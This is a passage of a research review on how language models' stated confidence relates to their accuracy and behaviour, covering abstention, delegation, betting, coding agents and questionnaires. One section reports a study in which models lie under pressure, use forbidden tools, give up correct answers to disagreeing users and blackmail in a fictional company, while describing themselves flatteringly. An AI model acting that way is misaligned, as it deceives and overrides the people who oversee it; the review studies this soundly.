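| Without the added line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the added line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

The added line had a very large effect, but raising the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at 90% than at 50%. A model also sometimes declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence in the answer.

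The same models therefore seem overconfident with one prompt and underconfident with the other. Without the line, all 12 versions gave so many wrong answers at the 75% threshold that they scored below zero. With it, they attempted only 7% of the questions at the 50% threshold, and 82% of those answers were right. Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, to the probability each model gave that its own answer was true, after correcting those probabilities using questions with known answers. At the 50% threshold, this method answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy and scored 0.092 instead of 0.025. The models evidently had useful information about many of the questions they declined.

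Moon tested whether the models could apply a threshold at all by showing them their own answers and telling them how likely each was to be correct. The prompt stated a threshold and asked them to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Overconfidence can't easily explain this, because the prompt supplied the probability. Some models, however, gave their own estimates about as much weight as the supplied ones. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own chances with the added line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

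Training a model to abstain did not stop the prompt's wording from affecting how often it answered. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer only above the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 90%. An evaluator who used only one of these prompts would misjudge how cautious the model was.

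### Whether actions match stated confidence

These studies seem to disagree about whether models act on their confidence, partly because they test it differently. Barkan and colleagues inferred the confidence cutoff from the models' own choices and found that the models accepted the contracts they had rated more likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues applied a stricter test by calculating the correct cutoff from the penalty. A model could abstain mainly on its least confident answers and still fail this test because its cutoff was too low or did not change with the penalty.

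*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports the weaker kind of agreement. It asked four models to rate their confidence on a ten-level scale, and these ratings predicted when the models later abstained. The ratings remained a significant predictor alongside confidence calculated from token probabilities, although they were worse than that measure at separating right answers from wrong ones. So a model's stated confidence can contain information about its later decisions that its token probabilities don't. But the models did not always use the right confidence cutoff for abstaining. According to Moon, GPT-4o in this study abstained on 47% of questions even when told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%.

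Moon's small models showed much weaker agreement between stated confidence and the decision to answer. They answered about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below, whereas the difference would be 100 points for a model that followed the rule. Their stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum, so there was little variation for their decisions to reflect.

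The evidence suggests that models act on their stated confidence in some settings but not in others. Agreement is strongest when a model gives its confidence and its decision together, and weakest when it has to adjust to a new penalty. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model whose stated confidence is well calibrated will also make well-calibrated decisions.

### Handing a question to a teammate

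Attitudes to risk matter less when declining to answer also gives a chance of winning the same prize. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, built a game of this kind, inspired by experiments in which animals can opt out of hard trials. A model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and its goal was to get as many right answers as possible for the team. Before playing, it saw the teammate's record on similar questions.

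A right answer earns the team one point whoever gives it, so the model should answer when it is more likely than its teammate to be right. Similarly, a person in the bets described earlier should back her own answer when her confidence exceeds the stated odds. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and its teammate is right 70% of the time. Delegating everything would earn about 70 points. If the model knew which questions it would get wrong and delegated only those, the team would earn about 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88 points.

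Ackerman tested models released since early 2024 on science questions and obscure factual questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer forms. He first tested each model outside the delegation game to find which questions it could answer. He then measured whether, in the game, it tended to keep those questions and delegate the others. A model could do this by recognising that a question looks hard for anyone, so he controlled for features such as topic and length. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

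Many models did keep the questions they could answer, but the relationship was weak. The correlation that remained after these controls (the partial correlation) was never above 0.3. When Ackerman measured confidence by token probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models tended to do better. The game did not ask for stated confidence, so it can't show whether the models' decisions matched the confidence they would have stated.

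These correlations measure how well a model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't, not whether it is overconfident. A model could delegate the right questions first but still keep far too many. Ackerman found that some models delegated too little, and that OpenAI's models were almost always biased towards answering. Some models were very reluctant to delegate even when their teammate's record was perfect. A learned preference for answering seems a more plausible explanation for that than overconfidence, because even a model completely sure of its own answer would expect only to break even by answering.

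The models' choices left most teams less accurate than their better player alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised its team's accuracy above the better player's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Models often relied on misleading clues, and several delegated more questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those. The models also changed their first-test answers on nearly 30% of the questions they kept, so the first test was an imperfect guide to what they knew during the game.

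### Betting on answers

A bet with a variable stake can reveal more than a choice between answering and declining. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study, three models predicted whether six others would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition, they started with a million units of an imaginary currency and also bet between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction, winning or losing the amount staked. Predictions backed by at least 40,000 units were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for those backed by fewer than 1,000.

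The size of the bet therefore ranked the predictions well, but it can't be converted directly into a probability. At even odds, a risk-neutral bettor would stake the maximum on anything more likely than not. Even a cautious bettor who wanted her money to grow as fast as possible in the long run would stake a fraction $2p - 1$ of it, where $p$ is her chance of winning. If that chance is 74%, she would stake 48%, far above this game's limit of 10%. The tiny stakes on these predictions would suggest severe underconfidence if the models were betting rationally, but the models may have used small numbers just to mean "less sure". The study also concerns confidence in other models' answers, so it doesn't show whether models are overconfident about their own.

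### Coding agents that predict their success

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Its user often has to decide whether to let it start, continue or submit its work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether agents' predictions could guide these decisions. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires substantial changes to real software. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success. It could read the code but couldn't run it.

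The table gives each model's actual success rate and its average estimate at several points. Each model based its first three estimates on a record of the work so far and its last on the finished code changes.

| Model | Actual success (%) | After 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
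| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 |

All three agents were overconfident about their finished work, by 34 to 55 percentage points. If a working solution earned one point and a faulty one lost one point, submitting would be worthwhile only when the chance of success was above 50%. The agents' average estimates were above that threshold, but only 35% of GPT-5.2-Codex's solutions worked, so submitting all of them would yield 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 points per task. Kaddour and colleagues asked only for estimates, so they did not test whether the agents would decline any tasks.

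The agents' confidence fell as the work went on, but it fell by similar amounts on successful and unsuccessful tasks, so the drop did not come from recognising which attempts would fail. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 31 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident, then became overconfident again on the finished work. Measuring at only one point could therefore have shown either overconfidence or underconfidence. Its ranking score was between 0.52 and 0.62 during the work and 0.55 at the end, where 0.5 is chance.

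Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked agents to estimate their own chances of success after every step on an easier set of software tasks. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The two studies used different models and tasks. Kaddour and colleagues also had a separate agent make the estimates by reviewing the record of the work, and they told it to look for signs of confusion, which may have lowered its estimates.

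Low success rates could also make the agents look more overconfident, as happens with people on hard quizzes. The low ranking scores are therefore more informative than the average gap, because they show that the agents could barely tell their successes from their failures on these tasks, whether they were overconfident or underconfident on average.

The agents seem to have been too easily convinced by plausible code, whoever wrote it. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own model's work 23 percentage points higher than other models' work, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's work 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about their own model's work and about other models' work. When Kaddour and colleagues told the agents to look for bugs, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad work, so it had become more pessimistic but no better at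 finding mistakes.

### Stopping before the list is complete

On some tasks, a model expresses confidence that its answer is complete by stopping. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to find every solution to problems that had many. In some problems, the model had to list every timetable that avoided clashes between courses, teachers and rooms. In others, it had to list every group of numbers from a set that added up to a given total. For the numbers 1 to 6 and a total of 7, the solutions are 1+6, 2+5, 3+4 and 1+2+4. A model that lists only the three pairs has perfect precision, because all its answers are correct, but only 75% recall, because it found three of the four solutions.

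After each list, the model gave its confidence from 0 to 100, and Guan and colleagues compared this with its recall. They tested three models that reason briefly (Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini) and three that reason at length (Qwen3-8B with the mode on, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini). On the timetables, all three models that reason briefly had calibration errors above 78 percentage points, typically because they found few solutions but reported high confidence. They stayed confident as the number of solutions to find grew and their recall fell. The models that reason at length found more solutions and were less confident, but only o4-mini had an error below 10 points, and the other two had errors above 56.

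Ability explains part of the difference, and Guan and colleagues did not match the models for it. A model that finds more solutions has higher recall and so is less overconfident. But the models also seem to stop before they have found everything they could. Combining the lists from 32 separate attempts by Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode raised its recall from 10% to 50% on the timetables and from 21% to 51% on the sums. For the brief reasoners, adding a remark that there might be other solutions also improved recall.

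In these experiments, the models stop early and then express high confidence, so their actions appear to match their statements. This match is less informative than it seems, because the models give their confidence only after they have stopped. They may have stopped because of a trained preference for short answers, then reported high confidence in whatever they had produced. The task also set no penalty for missing a solution, so there is no attempt threshold against which to judge the decision to stop.

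It is also unclear what the confidence refers to. If a model takes the question to be about whether its listed solutions are valid, high confidence may be justified. In reasoning mode, 86% of the sums Qwen3-8B listed were right, though its lists contained only 21% of all the solutions. A model that takes the question to be about completeness could still be giving the probability that its list is complete, rather than its recall. If it knows that it has found nine of ten solutions, its recall is 90%, but that probability should be zero. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by asking how many solutions are still missing, then offering points for each new one and deducting points for further searching. Stopping after predicting many more solutions would indicate a habit of stopping, while stopping after wrongly predicting none would indicate that the model was acting on its overconfidence.

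## Questionnaires given to language models, and whether the answers predict behaviour

A questionnaire could help check the tasks described so far. If a task detects a general tendency to overconfidence, the models that most overestimate their scores on it should also describe themselves as unusually capable. In people, however, a questionnaire about general competence hardly predicted confidence on the blurred images. With models, researchers first have to find out whether the answers describe the particular model at all.

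### A repeatable score for self-efficacy

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that she can do what she sets out to do. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which psychologists have long used with people. Respondents rate ten statements, such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort", from 1 ("not at all true") to 4 ("exactly true"), so totals run from 10 to 40. The models completed the scale in four conditions: with no task beforehand, after answering three maths questions, after answering three common-sense questions, and after summarising three texts.

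By the usual standards, the answers were very reliable. Jackson and colleagues repeated each condition three times, and 380 of the 400 item scores were identical all three times. Changing the order of the statements left 39 of the 40 totals unchanged, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.79 and 0.92. The table shows the totals for five of the models.

| Model | No task | After maths | After common sense | After summaries |
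|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |

Some models gave very different answers in different conditions. Across all ten models, totals with no task had a correlation of only 0.06 with totals after maths and 0.09 with totals after summaries. The correlations are this low largely because of Qwen3-30B, and without it they rise to 0.59 and 0.45. With no task, Qwen3-30B gave every statement the lowest rating and rejected the idea that "effort" could apply to it. After three maths questions, its total was 30.

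The models averaged 23.6 overall, compared with 29.6 for people. The scale has no correct total to compare their answers with, so the lower average doesn't mean the models are underconfident. National averages for people range from 20.2 in Japan to 33.2 in Costa Rica, and those figures alone don't show that one country judges itself more accurately than the other. The statements are also written for respondents who make an effort and cope with difficulties. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model trained not to describe itself in human terms may score low for that reason alone.

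The totals had little to do with performance. All ten models answered every maths and common-sense question correctly, yet their totals after the maths questions ranged from 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31 for Grok 4. The models' performance differed only on the summaries. Most errors were in the summary of a medical note, but Grok 4, which rated itself highest, also missed details in at least one other text. Three questions per task are too few to show how self-ratings relate to ability in general, but the study shows that a model can give almost exactly the same questionnaire answers each time even when they don't track how well it performs.

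Jackson and colleagues also asked the models whether they were sure of their ratings. When models changed their ratings, they usually lowered them. Gemma 3 27B's post-summary total fell from 21 to 10 after three such questions. The first ratings may have been too high, but a model that has learned to give way when a user seems doubtful would also lower its ratings, whatever they were at first.

### Answers that lean towards one end of the scale

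Agreeing with any of the ten statements in the self-efficacy scale raises the total score. A model that tends to give high ratings regardless of the statement would therefore get a high and apparently consistent score. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models for this tendency, using 29 scales and tasks that measure personality and willingness to take risks. Large groups of people had also completed all of these scales and tasks.

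Many personality questionnaires include reversed items, which make the habit visible. A nervous person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", whereas someone who just favours high ratings will agree with both. If $R_f$ is a respondent's average rating of the ordinary items, $R_r$ her average rating of the reversed ones, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale, then

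$$\text{trait} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f - R_r), \qquad \text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f + R_r) - m$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent who rates worrying at 4 and keeping cool at 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A respondent who rates both at 4 has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1.

Among nearly 21,000 people, those who gave high ratings to the ordinary items tended to give low ratings to the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five personality traits. Across the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. If $\rho$ is this correlation, bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the differences between respondents. For nervousness, the share is (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, in models and (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, in people. Over all five traits, it is 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people.

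The same habit of choosing high or low ratings can make a scale look reliable. The more reversed items a scale or task had, the less consistent the models' answers were, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 measures. With few or no reversed items, alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. With equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, the consistency almost disappeared. The self-efficacy scale has no reversed items, so this habit could produce alphas like those Jackson and colleagues found.

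The models' ratings in the self-efficacy study did vary with the content of the statements. Nearly all the models gave their lowest rating to a statement about getting one's way when opposed, and most gave high ratings to one about finding several solutions to a problem. But a pattern that all models share can't distinguish more confident models from less confident ones.

Meyer and colleagues' percentages describe differences between models, so they would also be high if models hardly differed in personality, and they don't prove that models have no lasting dispositions. None of the 29 measures was designed for overconfidence. The bias was about half as large in the ten proprietary models as in the open ones, but still more than twice that of the average person. Some models favoured high ratings and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the bias.

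Behavioural tasks had the same problem. In a choice between two lotteries, the equivalent of a reversed item is to label the riskier one A on some trials and B on others. This separates a preference for risk from a preference for the letter B, because only a model that prefers risk should switch letters. When tasks balanced the labels, the models' choices no longer looked consistent, so tasks need this check too.

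Researchers could apply the same check to stated confidence, since a higher number nearly always means more confidence. They could ask in separate conversations how likely an answer is to be right and how likely it is to be wrong. If a model gives 80% and 60%, the formulas above, with a midpoint of 50, yield a confidence of 60% and a bias of 20 points towards high numbers. Asking only the first question would count those 20 points as part of the model's confidence.

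A model may also recognise what a questionnaire is meant to measure. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The models matched items to traits with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. When told to aim for a particular score, the best models missed it by about 0.1 points per item, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

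Most models showed no clear sign of having memorised the wording of the items. Han and colleagues gave them the name of a questionnaire and an item number, then compared their output with the real item. The average similarity was 0.31, no better than the 0.32 for a general description of the trait. GPT-5 had memorised a good deal of the wording, with a similarity of 0.56, and it supplied the missing keyword for 79% of items.

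The score of 0.94 is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can work out that being "reserved" relates to extraversion without having seen the questionnaire. Models can aim at a score when asked, but that doesn't show they do so unasked. Still, given this ability, training could teach a model to answer modestly about itself without making it more cautious in its judgements about particular questions. A low narcissism score would then be little evidence of whether the model overestimates its chances on a test.

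### Whether models can predict their own behaviour

Researchers can test a model's description of itself by comparing it with what the model does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison for nine behaviours:

- answering academic questions correctly
- giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees
- choosing an answer that earns more points but is wrong
- making different decisions about people depending on their age, sex or race
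- lying under pressure
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- handing such a customer over to a human colleague
- acting harmfully in a fictional company, for instance by blackmailing someone

The study tested six small or medium-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the leading three with and without reasoning.

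Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model showed each behaviour in a range of situations. When the behaviour was giving up correct answers, for example, the situations were academic subjects such as law or biology. The researchers then described each situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would behave that way. The correlation between the predicted and measured rates shows how well the model predicts in which situations the behaviour is more likely. A model that gave the same prediction for every situation scored zero.

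They also gave models more information and changed whom the question was about. The table shows the average correlations for all the behaviours and for accuracy on academic questions alone. The two rows for past results leave out the fictional company.

| Basis of the prediction | All behaviours | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Description, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Description, asked about AI in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
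| Own past results, read by the model itself | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| The same past results, read by an outside analyst | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

When the models had only a description to go on, their predictions about themselves had almost no relation to what they did. Random error can't explain this, because the predictions had reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, and Blandfort and Pawar left out results where the measured behaviour had a reliability below 0.5. By the formula given earlier, the highest possible correlation was therefore at least √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. Like the answers on the self-efficacy scale, the predictions were repeatable but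 not valid.

Part of the explanation is that the models' answers were more flattering when the question was about themselves. When asked how often they would use a forbidden tool, their answer was practically never, whatever the situation. Their answers varied more when the question was about AI in general. For harmful behaviours, their predictions were an average of 15 percentage points lower when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI in general. The general question predicted their behaviour at least as well.

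The outside analyst was always Claude Sonnet 4, which saw the same past results as the model that had produced them. It predicted better (0.28 compared with 0.19), perhaps because it was better at extrapolating from such records. To separate skill from self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read the past results of all six. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own results and 0.25 when it read another model's, so models gained nothing from the results being their own.

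Accuracy on academic questions is the behaviour most relevant to overconfidence, but it is also the one on which models differ least. Mostly the same subjects were hard for all of them, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model, so there was little self-knowledge to detect. The correlation of 0.06 mainly shows that models could not predict from a description which subjects would be hard. Their predictions were better when they were given the questions (0.43), though predictions about AI in general were nearly as good (0.40). Other models' accuracy was a far better predictor (0.83).

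When the models predicted their accuracy from descriptions, they underestimated it by an average of 8 percentage points, but after seeing the exact questions, they overestimated it by 7. A researcher could have reported either underconfidence or overconfidence, depending on what she showed the models. To predict a refusal, a model only has to predict how it would respond, but to predict its accuracy, it must also judge whether its answer is right. Blandfort and Pawar therefore don't treat the accuracy result as a pure measure of self-knowledge.

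The leading models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so a model could be describing how it acted before the training.

All these correlations compare situations within one model. They show that a model's answers rarely predict where it is more likely to misbehave or make mistakes. They don't show whether the models that predict the highest rates for themselves also have the highest actual rates, which is what matters for ranking models by overconfidence with a questionnaire.

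### Ratings of a particular answer

Models do better when they rate an answer they have just given. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 tasks, including coding, mathematics, translation and recognising emotions. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10. Three ratings covered competence, meaning how much effort the task took, how well the model understood it and how able the model was to do it. Three more covered pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. The model always rated its confidence last so that this wouldn't influence the other ratings.

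Effort and ability ratings were generally the best predictors of failure. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the ranking score described earlier, where 0.5 is chance, and reversed the effort ratings because higher effort was associated with failure. On the harder tasks, the best of the seven ratings outperformed confidence by an average of 7 percentage points for proprietary models and 9 for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated because the best rating for each model was chosen after seeing the results. But effort also gave the largest improvement when added to confidence in a statistical model. The ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added very little on their own.

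Ratings of effort were usually the most informative on tasks that required reasoning, while ratings of confidence and ability did better on tasks that mainly required recalling a fact. This makes sense, because a model can fail to know a capital city without any effort. Asking for confidence more carefully also narrowed the gap between the ratings. When GPT-5.2 mini had to list four possible answers with a confidence for each, its confidence reached a ranking score of 0.89, the same as its simple rating of ability.

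A rating could predict failure just by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked this using difficulty ratings from an outside source. After they controlled for difficulty, the competence ratings were still largely useful for predicting failure. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, as we would expect if the ratings reflect the model as well as the task. But the researchers did not ask the models how much effort the tasks would take AI in general, a comparison that removed most signs of self-knowledge in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments.

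A model's rating of its effort is a useful warning of failure, but it doesn't measure overconfidence, because a rating of 4 out of 10 isn't an estimate of the chance of being right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that effort ratings were less over-optimistic than confidence ratings, but they first converted the effort ratings into estimated probabilities of success, and a different conversion would give a different amount of optimism. The ranking score is more informative because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

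The ratings also affected some models' behaviour more than others'. In a separate experiment, models could abstain from hard questions after considering their effort, ability or confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it got 32% of the questions it chose to answer right, rising to 39% when it first considered effort and 42% when it considered all three. Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 52% and 53% throughout because it did little to avoid the questions it would get wrong. Its ratings did become more informative, so the problem was that it didn't use them well to decide which questions to answer, as in the experiments with penalties for wrong answers.

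### A gap that is not overconfidence

Some researchers use "overconfidence" for any gap between a model's description of itself and its behaviour. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested altruism in 24 models. They rated 15 statements about helping others on a scale from 1 to 7, and their average rating was 5.65. They also made 17 choices, three times each, between an option that favoured oneself and one that favoured others. Andric rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100%:

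$$\frac{5.65 - 1}{6} \approx 77.5\%$$

The models chose the option that favoured others 65.6% of the time. Andric calls the 11.9-percentage-point difference overconfidence and classifies three-quarters of the models as overconfident.

The two percentages measure different things. A model that rates its agreement with a statement about altruism at 5.65 out of 7 hasn't predicted that it will choose the generous option 77.5% of the time. The size of the gap also depends on which choices the researcher includes. If she asked for a donation of $1 instead of $100, models would probably choose the generous option more often, and the apparent overconfidence would shrink. The difference score on a quiz doesn't have this problem, because a person who estimates 8 right answers is estimating their score on the same ten questions that the researcher marks.

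The task also asked models to advise a friend rather than choose for themselves. In one scenario, the options were to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. A model might recommend waiting because an untrained swimmer could drown too, and that advice would count as selfish. Andric acknowledges that the framing changes what the task measures, and says "overconfidence" is shorthand for the mismatch in outputs.

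Even with better-matched measures, a study of altruism would test something different from overconfidence about accuracy or ability. If a model predicted that it would make the generous choice in 14 of 17 scenarios and did so in 11, it would have overestimated its generosity. This might be related to overestimating a test score, but a researcher would have to show that the same models do both.

Andric's study compares models with one another, unlike Blandfort and Pawar's correlations. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic tended to make more generous choices, with a correlation of 0.36. With 24 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.66. That range is too wide to show whether self-ratings of altruism are useless or a reasonable guide to behaviour.

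### What could serve as a standard

The general competence questionnaires that psychologists give to people are a poor standard for models. The statements may not apply to models, and a tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the statement can produce most of the differences in their scores. Adding reversed items would reveal this bias, but researchers would still need evidence that the remaining score predicts behaviour.

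A better assessment would give every model the same unpublished test questions, some easy and some hard, and the same questions about its confidence. Each model would predict its total score, then estimate the chance that each answer was right or, in a separate conversation, wrong. Researchers could compare every estimate with the answer key. This would be both a structured assessment and a behavioural task, so the best check on it would be a task that requires a different kind of response, such as betting or abstaining.

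Suppose a questionnaire and a task disagree about which models are most overconfident. The questionnaire may be invalid, or the task may be, or each may measure something different. A model could describe itself modestly in general and still be too sure of its answers about history. Let $q$ be the correlation between the questionnaire and true overconfidence, and $t$ the same for the task. If their errors are unrelated, the expected correlation between the two measures is

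$$r_{QT} = q\,t$$

A correlation of 0.2 between a questionnaire and a behavioural task could mean that the task measures overconfidence perfectly and the questionnaire has a validity of only 0.2. It could equally mean the reverse, or that both have a validity of about 0.45. The correlation alone doesn't favour any of these explanations, so a researcher who treats the questionnaire as the standard has assumed that the task is at fault.

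A third measure, such as how models bet, can help to separate the explanations. If $W$ is the new measure and its errors are also unrelated to the others, then

$$t^2 = \frac{r_{QT}\; r_{TW}}{r_{QW}}$$

For example, suppose the questionnaire correlates 0.16 with the task and 0.12 with the bets, while the task and the bets correlate 0.48. Then $t^2$ is 0.64, so the task has a validity of 0.8 and the questionnaire 0.2. In practice, these estimates would be very uncertain, because even with 56 models, an observed correlation of 0.12 is compatible with true values from about −0.15 to 0.37. The formula would also give misleading results if the same response habit, such as a preference for high numbers, affected two of the measures.

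## Whether a language model has one stable tendency to overconfidence

Comparing a questionnaire, a task and a bet makes sense only if there is one tendency that all three could measure. Researchers still dispute whether overconfidence is a lasting trait in people. For language models, they must also decide what the trait would belong to.

### What a disposition would mean

A model with a general disposition to overconfidence would overrate its chances of success across different tasks, prompt wordings and repeated tests, whether it expressed its confidence in numbers, words or bets. The pattern would also have to come from the model itself. If a company added a hidden instruction to every conversation telling the model to sound sure of itself, the model would look consistently overconfident, but the tendency would disappear when the company removed the instruction.

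If overconfidence is a stable tendency, the models that are more overconfident than others about logic puzzles should also be more overconfident than others about biology. This can hold even if every model is more overconfident about logic puzzles than about biology.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one respondent. The obvious choice is a set of weights, the numbers in the network that training has adjusted, although the same weights can answer as a cautious doctor or a boastful salesman depending on the prompt, and with or without written reasoning. A product name such as ChatGPT can also cover different weights from one month to the next, so a retest may compare two different models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports results for eight models, but two of them are Qwen3 235B with its reasoning mode on and off. Counting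 Qwen3 235B twice is reasonable for studying how systems behave in use, but not for collecting independent respondents.

Even models with different weights may be closely related, because a company tends to reuse its data and training methods. Suppose a researcher tests $n$ models in families of $k$, and that members of the same family correlate $\rho_x$ on one overconfidence score and $\rho_y$ on another. A correlation between the two scores is then roughly as uncertain as one from

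$$\frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

unrelated models. With 40 models in eight families of five, and family correlations of 0.7 on both scores, this is about 13.5. An observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with true values from 0.22 to 0.70 if the 40 models were unrelated, but from about −0.06 to 0.82 in this case.

### Steady confidence on one task

A model's average stated confidence can be quite steady even when its accuracy isn't. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, by Lee (2026), describes confidence as "a per-model trait". Lee gave six models three short exam answers about happiness, written by students aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked which student wrote each one. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't say where the answers came from. The last column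 comes from a separate condition in which models divided 100% among the three students, and measures how evenly they spread the probability, from 0 for complete certainty to 1.58 for an even split.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Gap (points) | Spread of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 67 | −27 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 87 | +10 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 64 | +1 | 1.25 |
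| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 73 | +38 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 86 | +60 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 88 | +65 | 1.11 |

Lee also varied how the prompt introduced the answers, for instance as part of a college biology exam. Each model's average confidence across all four versions was within about 2 points of the figure above. Each model's confidence was a poor predictor of which of its answers were right, and three of the six models were more confident when they were wrong.

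However, a model can be consistently confident without being consistently overconfident. Across these six models, the gap correlates −0.97 with accuracy and 0.71 with confidence, so the ranking again depends heavily on ability. The results also come from one task with three texts, which is too little evidence to establish a trait. At least one model's apparent confidence changed with the elicitation method. GPT-4o was among the most confident models when it gave a single rating, but it spread its probabilities as widely as Claude Fable 5 did.

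*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports the same steady confidence in a larger study with more varied material. Five models answered 10,000 reasoning problems. Most of their confidence figures were above 90%, although their accuracy varied considerably.

### Personas and difficulty

Changing the prompt can change a model's confidence without changing how much it knows. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, released between February and May 2024. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at school, college and expert level. In one condition, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. In another, it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In a third, it estimated how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, and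 answered them in a separate prompt.

The table shows average calibration errors in percentage points, recalculated from the results for each subject and level because the published averages for Claude and GPT-4o are swapped.

| Model | One question, answered first | Ten questions, answered first | Ten questions, estimate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
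| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The last two columns both cover sets of ten questions, so the difference between them comes mainly from whether the model answered first. Leaving out the answers helped most on hard questions. Claude's error fell from 65.0 to 16.7 points on expert physics, but rose from 7.9 to 17.1 on college biology, where it got about 90% of the questions right. Xu and colleagues note that their method may cause underconfidence on easy tasks.

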